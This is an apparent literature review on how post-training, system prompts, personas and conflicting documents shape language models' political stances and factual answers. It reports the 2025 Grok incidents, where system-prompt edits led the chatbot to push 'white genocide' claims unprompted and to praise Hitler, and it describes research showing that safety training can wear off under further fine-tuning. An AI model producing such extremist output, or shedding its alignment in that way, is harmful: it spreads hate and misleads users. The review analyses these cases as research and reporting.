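Human rights questions test the boundary between topics on which models take a firm view and those on which they give balanced answers. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) asked models about 205 national and ethnic groups, using 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For example, they asked whether a given group should have the right to be free from slavery. They argue that a model should simply say yes, because the Declaration applies to everyone.

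They counted a reply as hedging if it mentioned an opposing view, even in passing, unless it did so only to refute that view. They checked separately whether the reply affirmed the right. The table gives the share of groups for which each model hedged or affirmed the right at least once.

| Model | Hedged | Failed to affirm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% |
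| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged about more groups than any other model tested, but it also affirmed rights for the most groups. It usually answered yes and then mentioned the other side. How often a model gives a verdict can evidently vary separately from how often it presents both sides, so a survey that records only hedging may miss a firm answer.

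No model hedged on slavery or torture. Models hedged most often on the right to take part in elections, and most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. They also hedged more on property, protest and displacement than on most other topics. One model affirmed the right of return for a stateless minority, citing the Declaration. When asked the same question about people from a particular country, it gave arguments against the right, including national security, under a separate heading.

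Javed and colleagues conclude that the group named in the question is the strongest predictor of these behaviours. Their measure of strength, Cramér's V, makes this look clearer than it is. For a yes-or-no outcome,

V = √(χ²/n)

where n is the number of replies and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the factor made no difference. Random variation alone makes χ² about one less than the number of categories. With 4,738 replies per model, chance gives a V of about √(204/4,738) = 0.21 for the 205 groups, but only √(22/4,738) = 0.07 for the 23 questions.

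Subtracting the part of χ² expected by chance changes the comparison between the effects of the group and the right in question. For hedging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the group still matters more than the right (about 0.23 against 0.14). For GPT-4.1, the right matters slightly more (0.12 against 0.10). For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, differences between groups are no larger than expected by chance, while differences between rights are statistically significant. The topic therefore has a real effect in several models, and in some of them it matters more than the group.

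The wording of the question also affected the answers. Starting it with "Given their history" increased hedging in every model. Asking whether a group should be *denied* a right had mixed effects, and sometimes led models to defend the right more clearly. The first change encourages the model to consider disputes about the group, so it tests more than whether answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

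The pattern across rights matches the developers' rules fairly well. Slavery is one of OpenAI's examples of a question that deserves a plain answer, while the right of return is both a human right and a live political dispute, so two rules apply to it. An explanation based on pretraining text would predict much the same order, because people argue in print about whether refugees should return and hardly ever about whether slavery should be legal. Javed and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

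In one experiment, researchers tried to remove Mistral 7B's hedging by steering it, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's internal activity. Steering the model away from the group's identity made it affirm rights more often, and it could still name the countries' capitals. This suggests that the model could already endorse these rights, but mentioning a particular group made it less likely to do so. Mistral 7B is much smaller than the commercial models and had less safety training, so the result may not apply to them.

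### Training a model to the left or right

Direct training on political preferences shows how far post-training can move a stance. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first tested 15 multilingual models on the voting-advice statements described earlier, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept only the six models whose answers passed at least half of the rewording tests. Those six mostly leaned left, with few differences between languages. One exception was environmental protection, which got more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

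They then used DPO to train two of the six models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They made a left and a right version of each model, training each version on 20,000 examples built from 10,000 statements. In each example, the preferred reply agreed or disagreed with a statement as that side would, and the rejected reply did the opposite.

Most stances moved in the intended direction. The shift was much larger towards the right because the models already leaned left. It was nearly the same in all five languages, although every training example was in English. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-trained Llama's stance on the welfare state.

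If English preference training carries over almost fully to German and Italian, having less post-training in those languages should have little effect on a model's answers. This weakens one explanation for why models answer differently in different languages, at least in Western Europe. Chinese may be different, and Weeber and colleagues did not test it.

The training questions used the same templates as the test, so the models might have learned only how to fill in a political questionnaire. To check, the researchers asked them to write opinionated summaries on four issues. The right-trained versions wrote the least left-leaning texts and the left-trained versions the most, so the training also affected their free writing. But almost all the models still leaned left in their summaries.

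### Do models drift back?

Many companies train released models further for their own purposes. If post-training changes the pretrained model only slightly, this extra training could unintentionally bring back the pretrained behaviour.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues found that the effects of post-training can wear off with further training. They trained models towards one kind of output, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then trained them on examples of the opposite kind. The effect of the first training wore off quickly at the start, then more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. Larger models and models with more pretraining reverted more strongly. The researchers think this happens because pretraining uses so much more text that a small later dataset has less influence on the weights.

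The experiments did not test political stances. If the result carries over to them, trained neutrality on euthanasia should be easy to disturb, and the model should then lean much as the base model did. A trained condemnation of slavery should survive better, because the pretraining text also condemns it. Post-training may therefore look durable on the topics where it had the least to change.

### Installing views or choosing which to voice

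On one reading, post-training gives a model new views. The manifesto experiment supports this, since training on 10,000 political statements changed answers on most issues and in languages absent from the training. Gaebler and colleagues' results on topics left out of training also support it. A model that had only memorised the approved reply to each training question would not have changed its answers to other questions.

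On the other reading, pretraining supplies the views and post-training mostly determines which of them the assistant expresses. Ceron and colleagues began with a similar hypothesis, that pretraining largely shapes a model's views and post-training refines them, unless developers deliberately train for something else. Their OLMo results fit this hypothesis, because the base model's leanings persisted through each later stage. The retrained R1 and the left-leaning essays written by right-trained models also support this reading.

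A base model can already write a convincing case for or against euthanasia, because its training text contains both. Post-training can make either case, or a balanced survey of both, the default response without adding any new argument. This change of default is enough to explain trained neutrality and most refusals, and it also explains why Moore and colleagues found a sharper contrast between topics in Llama 3's chat model than in its base model.

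This explanation works less well for the right-trained models, whose answers moved against their original lean. Whether that change is a new view depends on how deep it goes, and the researchers did not try to argue the models out of it or train them back. Slocum and colleagues ran such tests on implanted facts, and the claims that passed were mostly ones that were already plausible to the model.

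In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, models trained to be neutral behave differently between tasks, which is some evidence that they still lean towards one side. If post-training had removed the lean, changing the task should not have brought it back.

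## System prompts, personas and the language of the question

A company can change a chatbot's answers without further training by editing the system prompt. The weights stay the same, so a model that defends a tax cut under one prompt and attacks it under another must be able to produce both answers. Prompt experiments are therefore weak evidence about where a stance came from, but they can show how easily it changes and whether the same prompt change affects stances on some topics more than others.

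### How an instruction moves an answer

When a network processes a fragment of text, it uses its activations for all earlier fragments. An instruction at the start of a conversation therefore affects what the network computes for the word "taxes" ten lines later, which in turn affects the probability of each possible answer.

A simple formula illustrates why one instruction might flip a model's answer on one topic but not on another. If p is the probability that the model supports a policy, then

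ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + c

where b is the model's lean without the instruction and c is the push from the instruction. Take an invented case in which c is −2. A model that supports legal euthanasia 60% of the time drops to 17%, so its usual answer flips. A model that supports equal pay 98% of the time drops to 87%, so its usual answer stays the same.

Real instructions rarely influence answers equally strongly on every topic. "Answer as a conservative" has clear implications for taxes but almost none for a dispute over the Kuril Islands. An instruction can also favor the answer the model already leans toward, and then the answer will not flip, even if the lean is weak.

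### Nine models and 24 disputes

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* mostly covers disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The researchers asked each question directly in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then changed the prompt in four ways, using three wordings for each, and checked whether the majority answer changed.

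Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, couldn't answer the translated questions. The table covers the other seven.

| Change to the prompt | Stances changed | Pairs of model and issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in a local language | 30 | 126 | 24% |
| One-line argument against the model's stance | 27 | 168 | 16% |
| One-line argument for each side | 25 | 168 | 15% |
| Reversed question | 15 | 168 | 9% |

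The researchers conclude that language has the strongest effect, but their comparison is biased towards that result. They asked about seven of the issues in two local languages and counted a change in either one, so the stance on each of these issues had two chances to change. Counting each language separately gives 175 tests, and the stance may have changed in as few as 17% of them. The arguments were also very short, and fuller ones might have changed more stances.

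The differences between issues are larger. The next table covers all nine models and shows how often the prompt changes altered a stance.

| Issue | Stances changed | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did demands for democracy trigger the Arab Spring? | 17 | 34 | 50% |
| Which side is justified in Kashmir? | 14 | 34 | 41% |
| Should religion play a role in social life and politics? | 11 | 27 | 41% |
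| Is American foreign policy imperialist? | 10 | 27 | 37% |
| Should women have the same rights as men? | 1 | 27 | 4% |
| Which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine? | 1 | 34 | 3% |
| Are the Palestinians oppressed? | 0 | 34 | 0% |
| Was the 2017 blockade of Qatar justified? | 0 | 34 | 0% |

The majority answers of all nine models were that the Palestinians are oppressed and that the blockade was unjustified, and no variation in the prompt changed either answer. But Mistral and GPT-4o-mini each gave the opposite answer on the blockade to at least one of the three direct wordings.

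Stances were firmer on issues where the models agreed. On the 11 issues where all nine gave the same direct answer, the prompts changed a stance in about 10% of tests, compared with about 25% on the other 13. Either similar training text or similar aims in post-training could explain this, as with the agreement between models in the surveys.

Stances that were stable under rewording did not always stay stable under the other changes. On the Arab Spring, seven of the nine models had given the same answer to all three direct wordings, but the prompts changed more stances on this issue than on any other. On Kashmir, eight of the nine had already given inconsistent answers to the direct wordings.

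One pair of GPT-5 replies suggests why. When asked directly, GPT-5 said that democracy was the main driver of the uprisings, alongside unemployment and corruption. After a brief counter-argument, it said that democracy was not the main driver, but still listed much the same causes.

Some changes of stance may not be reversals. The reversed version of "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" is the same question about the Israelis, and a person could consistently say yes to both. Eight of the nine models changed their stance exactly once on this issue. The reversed question could explain seven of those changes, but not DeepSeek's, because reversing the question never changed DeepSeek's stance on any issue.

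The only neutral position was o3-mini's on Kashmir. The model took no side when asked directly, but it took one after each of the four changes. DeepSeek kept to the Chinese government's position on Tibet, the South China Sea and minority rights under all four changes, but its position on Xinjiang changed under two of them.

Some of the changes in the study would probably have happened by chance, because the researchers sampled answers with a high level of randomness and did not compare the changes with those from simply repeating the direct questions. Chance should matter most on issues where the direct answers were already split, such as Kashmir.

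### Why the language of the question matters

For the seven issues with two local languages, the stance reversed between the languages in 18 of 49 cases. The model may be drawing on documents in the language of the question, which would fit Waight and colleagues' findings on state media.

The language of a question is also a clue to who is asking. A model that learned in post-training to please its users might favour Turkey when asked in Turkish because the user is probably Turkish, even if it draws on the same documents as it does in English. To help separate this explanation from the influence of Turkish documents, researchers could ask in English and add that the user lives in Ankara. If the answer moved just as far, the Turkish documents would not be needed to explain the change.

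Asking a model the same question in different languages works best for disputes between countries that speak different languages. It would reveal much less about euthanasia, because speakers of each language disagree among themselves about it.

### Naming an ideology or giving examples

A direct way to try to change a model's answers is to tell it which political side to take. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 yes-or-no questions. Half are about economic freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidising art, and half are about personal freedom, such as whether violent sports should be legal. For each model, the researchers compared the number of "yes" answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts.

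| How the prompt conveyed the side | Example | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the system prompt | "Behave as a person with a left ideology" | Small or inconsistent in most models |
| Positions on nine topics in the system prompt | The death penalty is inhumane and should go | About the same as the label |
| Four answered questions in the user's message | Should the death penalty be abolished completely? Yes | Large, mostly on economic freedom |

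Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were exceptions and shifted clearly on both kinds of question even with only a label. Mistral 7B also responded to the label, but mainly on personal freedom. The effect of giving answered questions as examples grew steadily as their number rose from one to nine. The examples probably worked better than the system prompt because they had the same format as the test and showed the model how that side would answer.

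Models may not hold their views on personal freedom more firmly than their views on the economy, although these results seem to show that they do. When the researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom, most models shifted even more, and in the wrong direction.

A model whose "yes" answers don't depend on what the question means would behave this way. Suppose the left-wing prompt produces ten more "yes" answers than the right-wing one on both the original and the reversed questions. The model then appears to move ten points towards freedom on the original questions and ten points away from it on the reversed ones, so its average movement is zero.

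In the final experiment, Bianchi and colleagues mixed both versions of the questions, gave nine examples and tested larger models in six languages. The two GPT-5 models again shifted on both economic and personal freedom in every language. Most of the other models shifted little, and mainly on personal freedom. Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English. Models had earlier seemed easier to shift on economic freedom, but this changed to personal freedom once the wording was balanced, so the earlier result is poor evidence of a difference between topics.

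Even the clear shifts may have involved weak preferences. In the experiment with four examples, the GPT-5 models and Gemma often changed their most likely answer, but the average probability of "yes" barely moved. This suggests that many of the flipped answers were close to 50/50.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. xAI edited Grok's system prompt repeatedly in 2025.

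Some of the edits concerned a single topic. In February, a change briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), in response to a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised edit that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and soon disabled the instruction.

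In early July xAI added broader instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

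xAI then tested which parts of its instructions had caused the behaviour. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, it blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human. xAI also said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. Part of the problem was therefore that Grok echoed whatever post it was replying to, which is different from taking one fixed side.

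The New York Times tested how edits to Grok's system prompt affected its answers to ordinary political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, when Grok had new instructions not to trust mainstream media blindly, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

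About a third of Grok's answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The gap between subjects grew, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. But answers on social issues did not all move in the same direction. Between 8 and 11 July, Grok changed its answer on the number of genders from potentially infinite to only two.

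Comparing prompts in this way is good evidence that the instructions affected the answers. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the public system prompt, also answered the same questions more neutrally. The comparison is much weaker evidence that Grok held its social views more firmly. The reported instructions mention the media and political correctness but not abortion, so they may have influenced answers on that subject less. The sample is also small, since a third of 41 questions is only about 14.

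The published prompts may be incomplete too. Willison points out that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident is missing from its published prompt history, so nobody outside the company could have used that record to test it. Live answers also depended on more than the prompt. According to heise online, Grok sometimes looked up Musk's statements before replying.

A move to the right does not mean that Grok ended up on the right. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans rated Grok the most left-wing on contentious political questions among the major models released by late summer 2025.

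### Do assigned personas drift back?

When a model is told to answer as a Republican, the persona may replace its usual stance, or the model may only be performing a different one. If the usual stance returns while the persona is still in the prompt, the persona has not replaced it.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, looked for this in persona debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They had GPT-3.5 write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters, each with opinions on all four topics. A third, "default" participant was told only "You are an American". Between rounds, each participant rated from 0 to 10 how serious the problem was, and these ratings were not added to the conversation.

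The partisan characters moved towards the views of the default participant, which barely changed. On guns, racism and climate change, the default participant leaned Democratic, and the Republican characters gave up much of their position. On immigration, it leaned towards neither side, and both the Republican and Democratic characters moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first round.

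The same drift occurred when no default participant took part and when Republican personas debated each other, so polite compromise could explain only some of it. Like-minded people, by contrast, usually become more extreme when they talk to each other. A later study, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), found that like-minded groups of models do shift each other's attitudes as people do, so the default lean isn't the only influence.

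Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's default views by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had generated as a Republican. The training took less than ten minutes. When they reran the debates with the original character descriptions, all the participants shifted towards the Republican view, including the Democratic characters. The prompts were the same in both sets of debates, so the difference came from the weights. These were weak models by current standards, and newer ones may keep to a persona for longer.

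A persona can also seem to work just because it agrees with the model's default. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared each decision with what the model did without the persona. In about three quarters of the 3,846 decisions, the default action was already acceptable for the character. Where the two differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on. Likewise, when a model with a left-wing persona supports environmental protection, it may be giving the answer it would have given anyway.

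### Does role play change what a model treats as true?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play 15 characters who believed things now known to be false. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. The study compared false claims from each character's era with other false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

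A system prompt was enough to make Llama identify itself as its assigned character every time. The researchers then had it assert one of the character's false beliefs and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A version trained on 300 in-character replies defended the belief only 14% of the time, and models with only a prompt did so even less often. When the claim was one that is true today and that the character would also have accepted, the trained version defended it 65% of the time. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character, so it wasn't just dropping the role.

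Truth probes gave a similar result. Training on in-character replies raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The probes may respond to how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true, but a statement's score did modestly predict whether the model would defend it.

More intensive training had a deeper effect. The researchers also trained Llama to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. Llama then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe scores rose by 0.12. It also became more likely to deny modern facts. A persona can therefore become more than a performance, but in these tests that took training, and even then the probe scores changed only partially.

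These results fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that models abandon false facts given in a prompt when challenged. Both experiments concern facts, on which the model has a well-supported answer to return to. It may have no such answer on euthanasia. The debates on immigration are the closest comparison, because the model's default view there leaned towards neither party. The characters still softened their positions, but they moved towards the middle instead of adopting one side's view.

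## Experiments with documents that contradict what a model learned

A document gives a model a specific answer rather than instructions on how to answer, as a persona does. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, so they often read text that contradicts what they learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights alone). A model that keeps its answer shows resistance to pressure. Comparing the facts on which a model keeps its answer is one way to test whether exposure strength or agreement in the data matters more.

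### The standard experiment

Researchers ask a model a question without any document and record the answer. They then show the model a document that supports a different answer and ask again. The model may keep its first answer, switch to the document's, or give a third one.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that later experiments followed, although its models were given the original passage when they first answered. The researchers kept the questions a model got right, then replaced the answer in each passage with another name, usually of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

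They summarised the results with a memorization ratio:

M = kept / (kept + switched)

M excludes cases where the model gives a third answer. If a model keeps its answer 20 times in 100, switches 40 times and gives a third answer 40 times, M is 33%, although the model kept its answer only 20% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an older Google model. T5 kept the old answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% of the time after training on questions about news articles. Larger versions kept the old answer more often. On questions from the training set, the rate rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

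The researchers trained most of this behaviour away by adding edited passages to the training data, which reduced M on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model still answered most of the original questions correctly, so the extra training probably changed how it used documents more than what it had stored. How often a model keeps its answer therefore depends partly on what it has learned to do with documents in general.

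### Better documents, fewer refusals to budge

Replacing one name in a passage can leave it making little sense. A sentence changed to name London as the capital of the United States may still mention the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch. One passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace as evidence.

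The same models that mostly kept their answers after a simple name swap usually changed them after reading the fluent passages. When given only two false passages on questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. The researchers had removed questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own supporting text, so weak starting answers are unlikely to explain the result.

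The models kept their original answers much more often when they received a supporting passage along with the contradicting one. With one passage for each answer, ChatGPT kept its original answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 did so 65% of the time, rising to about 80% on the most popular subjects. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B kept 33% of its answers when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the false one did.

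Both of these studies mostly tried to replace models' answers with false ones. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) used real documents to correct models' wrong answers. The models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They may have held many of the wrong answers weakly, which would make them easy to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a review of work by Augenstein's group, also concludes that artificial documents exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

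Recent models still follow false documents if the claims are plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that all five models could answer reliably on their own. After reading a document that argued for a plausible wrong answer, the models chose that answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older test sets, the models pointed out the conflict between the document and what they had learned in only about a third of their replies. When they pointed it out, they were much more likely to keep the right answer.

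In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that plausible claims are easier to implant through training.

### Scoring documents and subjects

The memorization ratio gives one number for a whole model, which does not show whether some subjects are easier to shift than others. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two scores that do. The persuasion score of a document c, for a question q, measures how far the document changes the probabilities of the possible answers a:

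persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here p(a | q) is the probability of an answer averaged over documents, and p(a | c, q) is its probability after the model reads document c. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over many documents:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose a model reads one of two equally likely documents before answering a question about a city. For a familiar city, it gives its usual answer 95% of the time after one document and 85% after the other. For an obscure city, it does so 90% and 10% of the time. The susceptibility scores would be 0.014 for the familiar city and 0.37 for the obscure one. With two equally likely documents, the susceptibility score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, on which Moore and colleagues based their inconsistency score. The same mathematics therefore describes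 how a model's answers change with the wording of a question and with the documents it reads.

The scores measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a document can have a high persuasion score even if it only makes the model more confident in its existing answer.

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, using 50 real and 50 invented names for each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open-ended, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no questions. The difference tended to grow with model size, and the smallest model showed no difference.

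The researchers also counted how often each name appeared near its answer in Pythia's training text. Susceptibility fell as this count rose, with a rank correlation of −0.23. Documents rarely had a large effect on the model's answers for the most common pairs, but their effect on rare pairs varied widely. This is direct evidence that the amount of exposure in training matters, though the correlation is weak and most of the variation has other causes.

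### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies disagree partly because they put models in different situations. The paper contrasts the 96% from Xie and colleagues with a single figure of 47% for how often Longpre's models kept their answers, but Longpre and colleagues report results that vary widely with the training data. The argument does not depend on the 47% figure, because Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests.

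It used 450 facts from PopQA, a set of questions mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The contradicting document was a single confident sentence with a wrong answer. Five models faced it in three situations:

- **Lone document.** The model reads the sentence and then the question.
- **Stated answer.** The model has already answered in an earlier turn. The user then writes "New source disagrees", gives the sentence and repeats the question.
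- **Instruction about sources.** The prompt tells the model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. This test used 100 of the facts.

Jeripity Venkata expects the main influence to be the quality of the text when the model sees a lone document, how well the model learned the fact after a stated answer, and the task itself when there is an instruction. The idea about the task comes from *Task Matters* (2025).

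The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Lone document | After stating its answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

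The instruction had by far the largest effect. Gemini almost always followed the document by default, even after giving its own answer, but it followed only 11.8% of documents when told to rely on what it had learned. A high rate of following documents is therefore not evidence that a model has lost its own answer or holds it weakly.

The way the table counts responses partly explains why DeepSeek looks the most resistant after stating an answer. DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, so it kept its original answer in only about 21% of cases.

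It is less clear why stating an answer made Claude and GPT-5.5 more resistant to the document. When GPT-5.5's answer was instead quoted in a single message after the words "You said", the model still followed the document 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the answer must appear as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation to have this effect. But only the two-turn version included the words "New source disagrees", which point out the conflict. Luo and colleagues found that models which flagged a conflict usually kept their answers, so this wording may explain some of the difference.

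### How much popularity matters

Jeripity Venkata divided the facts into three groups of 150 by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month. When the models saw one document alone, popularity made little difference to how often they followed it, except for Llama. When an answer had already been stated, four of the five models followed the document much less often on popular subjects.

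| Model | 27 to 373 views | 379 to 2,864 views | 2,893 to 492,490 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

A regression puts a size on the effect. If p is the probability that the model follows the document, then

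ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(views + 1)

For Claude, b is about −0.39. A tenfold increase in page views adds about 2.30 to the logarithm of the views, which lowers the log-odds of following the document by 0.39 × 2.30, or 0.90. This multiplies the odds by e^−0.90, or about 0.41. A starting probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) therefore falls to 79% (about 3.7 to 1), and a starting probability of 50% falls to 29%.

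This calculation assumes natural logarithms, since the study writes only "log". The table supports this. Typical view counts differ roughly a hundredfold between the least and most popular groups. Over that range, a coefficient of −0.39 would take Claude from 95% to about 77% with natural logarithms, but only to about 90% with base 10. The observed figure is 72%. A second regression, which pools all five models, gives −0.92. This is almost exactly what −0.40 becomes in base 10, so the larger coefficient may reflect a different base rather than a stronger effect.

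Popularity could be a proxy for other factors. Models initially answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and they are more likely to be right about famous subjects. Llama, at least, gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Some of the false answers were also absurd. One false sentence gave an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and a model that has learned more about Paul has more reason to reject it. When Jeripity Venkata removed every fact on which Llama had resisted a single document, the popularity effect shrank but remained significant.

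### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Nearly all the PopQA facts have one settled answer, so popularity mostly reflects how often a model has seen that answer. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added facts for which the training text probably contains conflicting answers. It compared about 2,500 static facts, about 2,500 facts that had changed over time, and 694 disputed facts.

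To separate static facts from changing ones, the researchers counted how often editors had revised each fact in Wikidata, a public database. Static facts had no revisions. They found disputed facts by searching controversial Wikipedia articles for words that one editor had changed and another had restored. They then gave three models real passages from Wikipedia. For static and changing facts, they also gave the models copies with a similar but wrong answer swapped in. For disputed facts, each passage supported one of the two competing answers.

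The researchers reasoned that a model's answer would be harder to shift if its training text contained competing answers. As that reasoning predicts, answers about static facts were the easiest to shift, though the researchers still call this surprising. Llama 2 7B switched to the document's answer on 78% of static facts, 61% of changing ones and 64% of disputed ones. The other two models were also easiest to shift on static facts.

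The number of revisions predicted a document's effect better than popularity did. Among changing facts, the number of revisions had a correlation of −0.27 with a version of the persuasion score, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The subject's popularity had a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1%. In a regression with several predictors, the coefficient was −0.08 for revisions and −0.05 for popularity. All the predictors together explained 14% of the variation, so exposure and agreement, as measured here, leave most of it unexplained.

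The models mostly did not hold on to their answers, although "harder to shift" suggests that they did. The table gives the results for Llama 2, with the last column calculated as the remainder after the other two.

| Kind of fact | Gave the document's answer | Kept a different answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Changing | 66% | 9% | 24% |
| Disputed | 65% | 9% | 26% |

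The share of kept answers rose by only 3 percentage points between static and changing facts, while the share of other answers rose by 15. A passage about a changing fact may name several people who have held the same post, which would make it easier to pick the wrong one. The models were also small and had little knowledge that could conflict with a document. Without a document, they answered only 7% to 13% of the static and changing questions correctly.

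If conflicting training text had left several competing answers in the weights, the models' unaided answers should vary more on changing facts than on static ones. Marjanović and colleagues tested this with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how the probability was spread over the groups. Llama 2's score was slightly lower for changing facts than for static ones, and the other two models' scores were slightly higher. Among the changing facts, the score had almost no correlation (0.003) with how far a document shifted the model's answers. The number of revisions predicts something about how a model responds to documents, but these results are not good evidence that competing answers in the weights are the reason.

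### Does the type of fact explain the disagreement?

Jeripity Venkata proposes that popularity matters more for stable facts, and that the number of revisions matters more for facts that change or are disputed. To check the claim about stable facts, the study counted revisions for its own 450 subjects. The count had no relation to popularity and did not help predict whether a model followed the document.

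This is a weak test of the proposal. The count covered every edit to a subject's Wikidata entry, so a correction to a politician's date of birth counted even when the question was about the politician's father. Marjanović and colleagues counted only revisions to the fact in question. More importantly, Jeripity Venkata did not test a set of changing or disputed facts, so only the earlier study supports the other half of the proposal.

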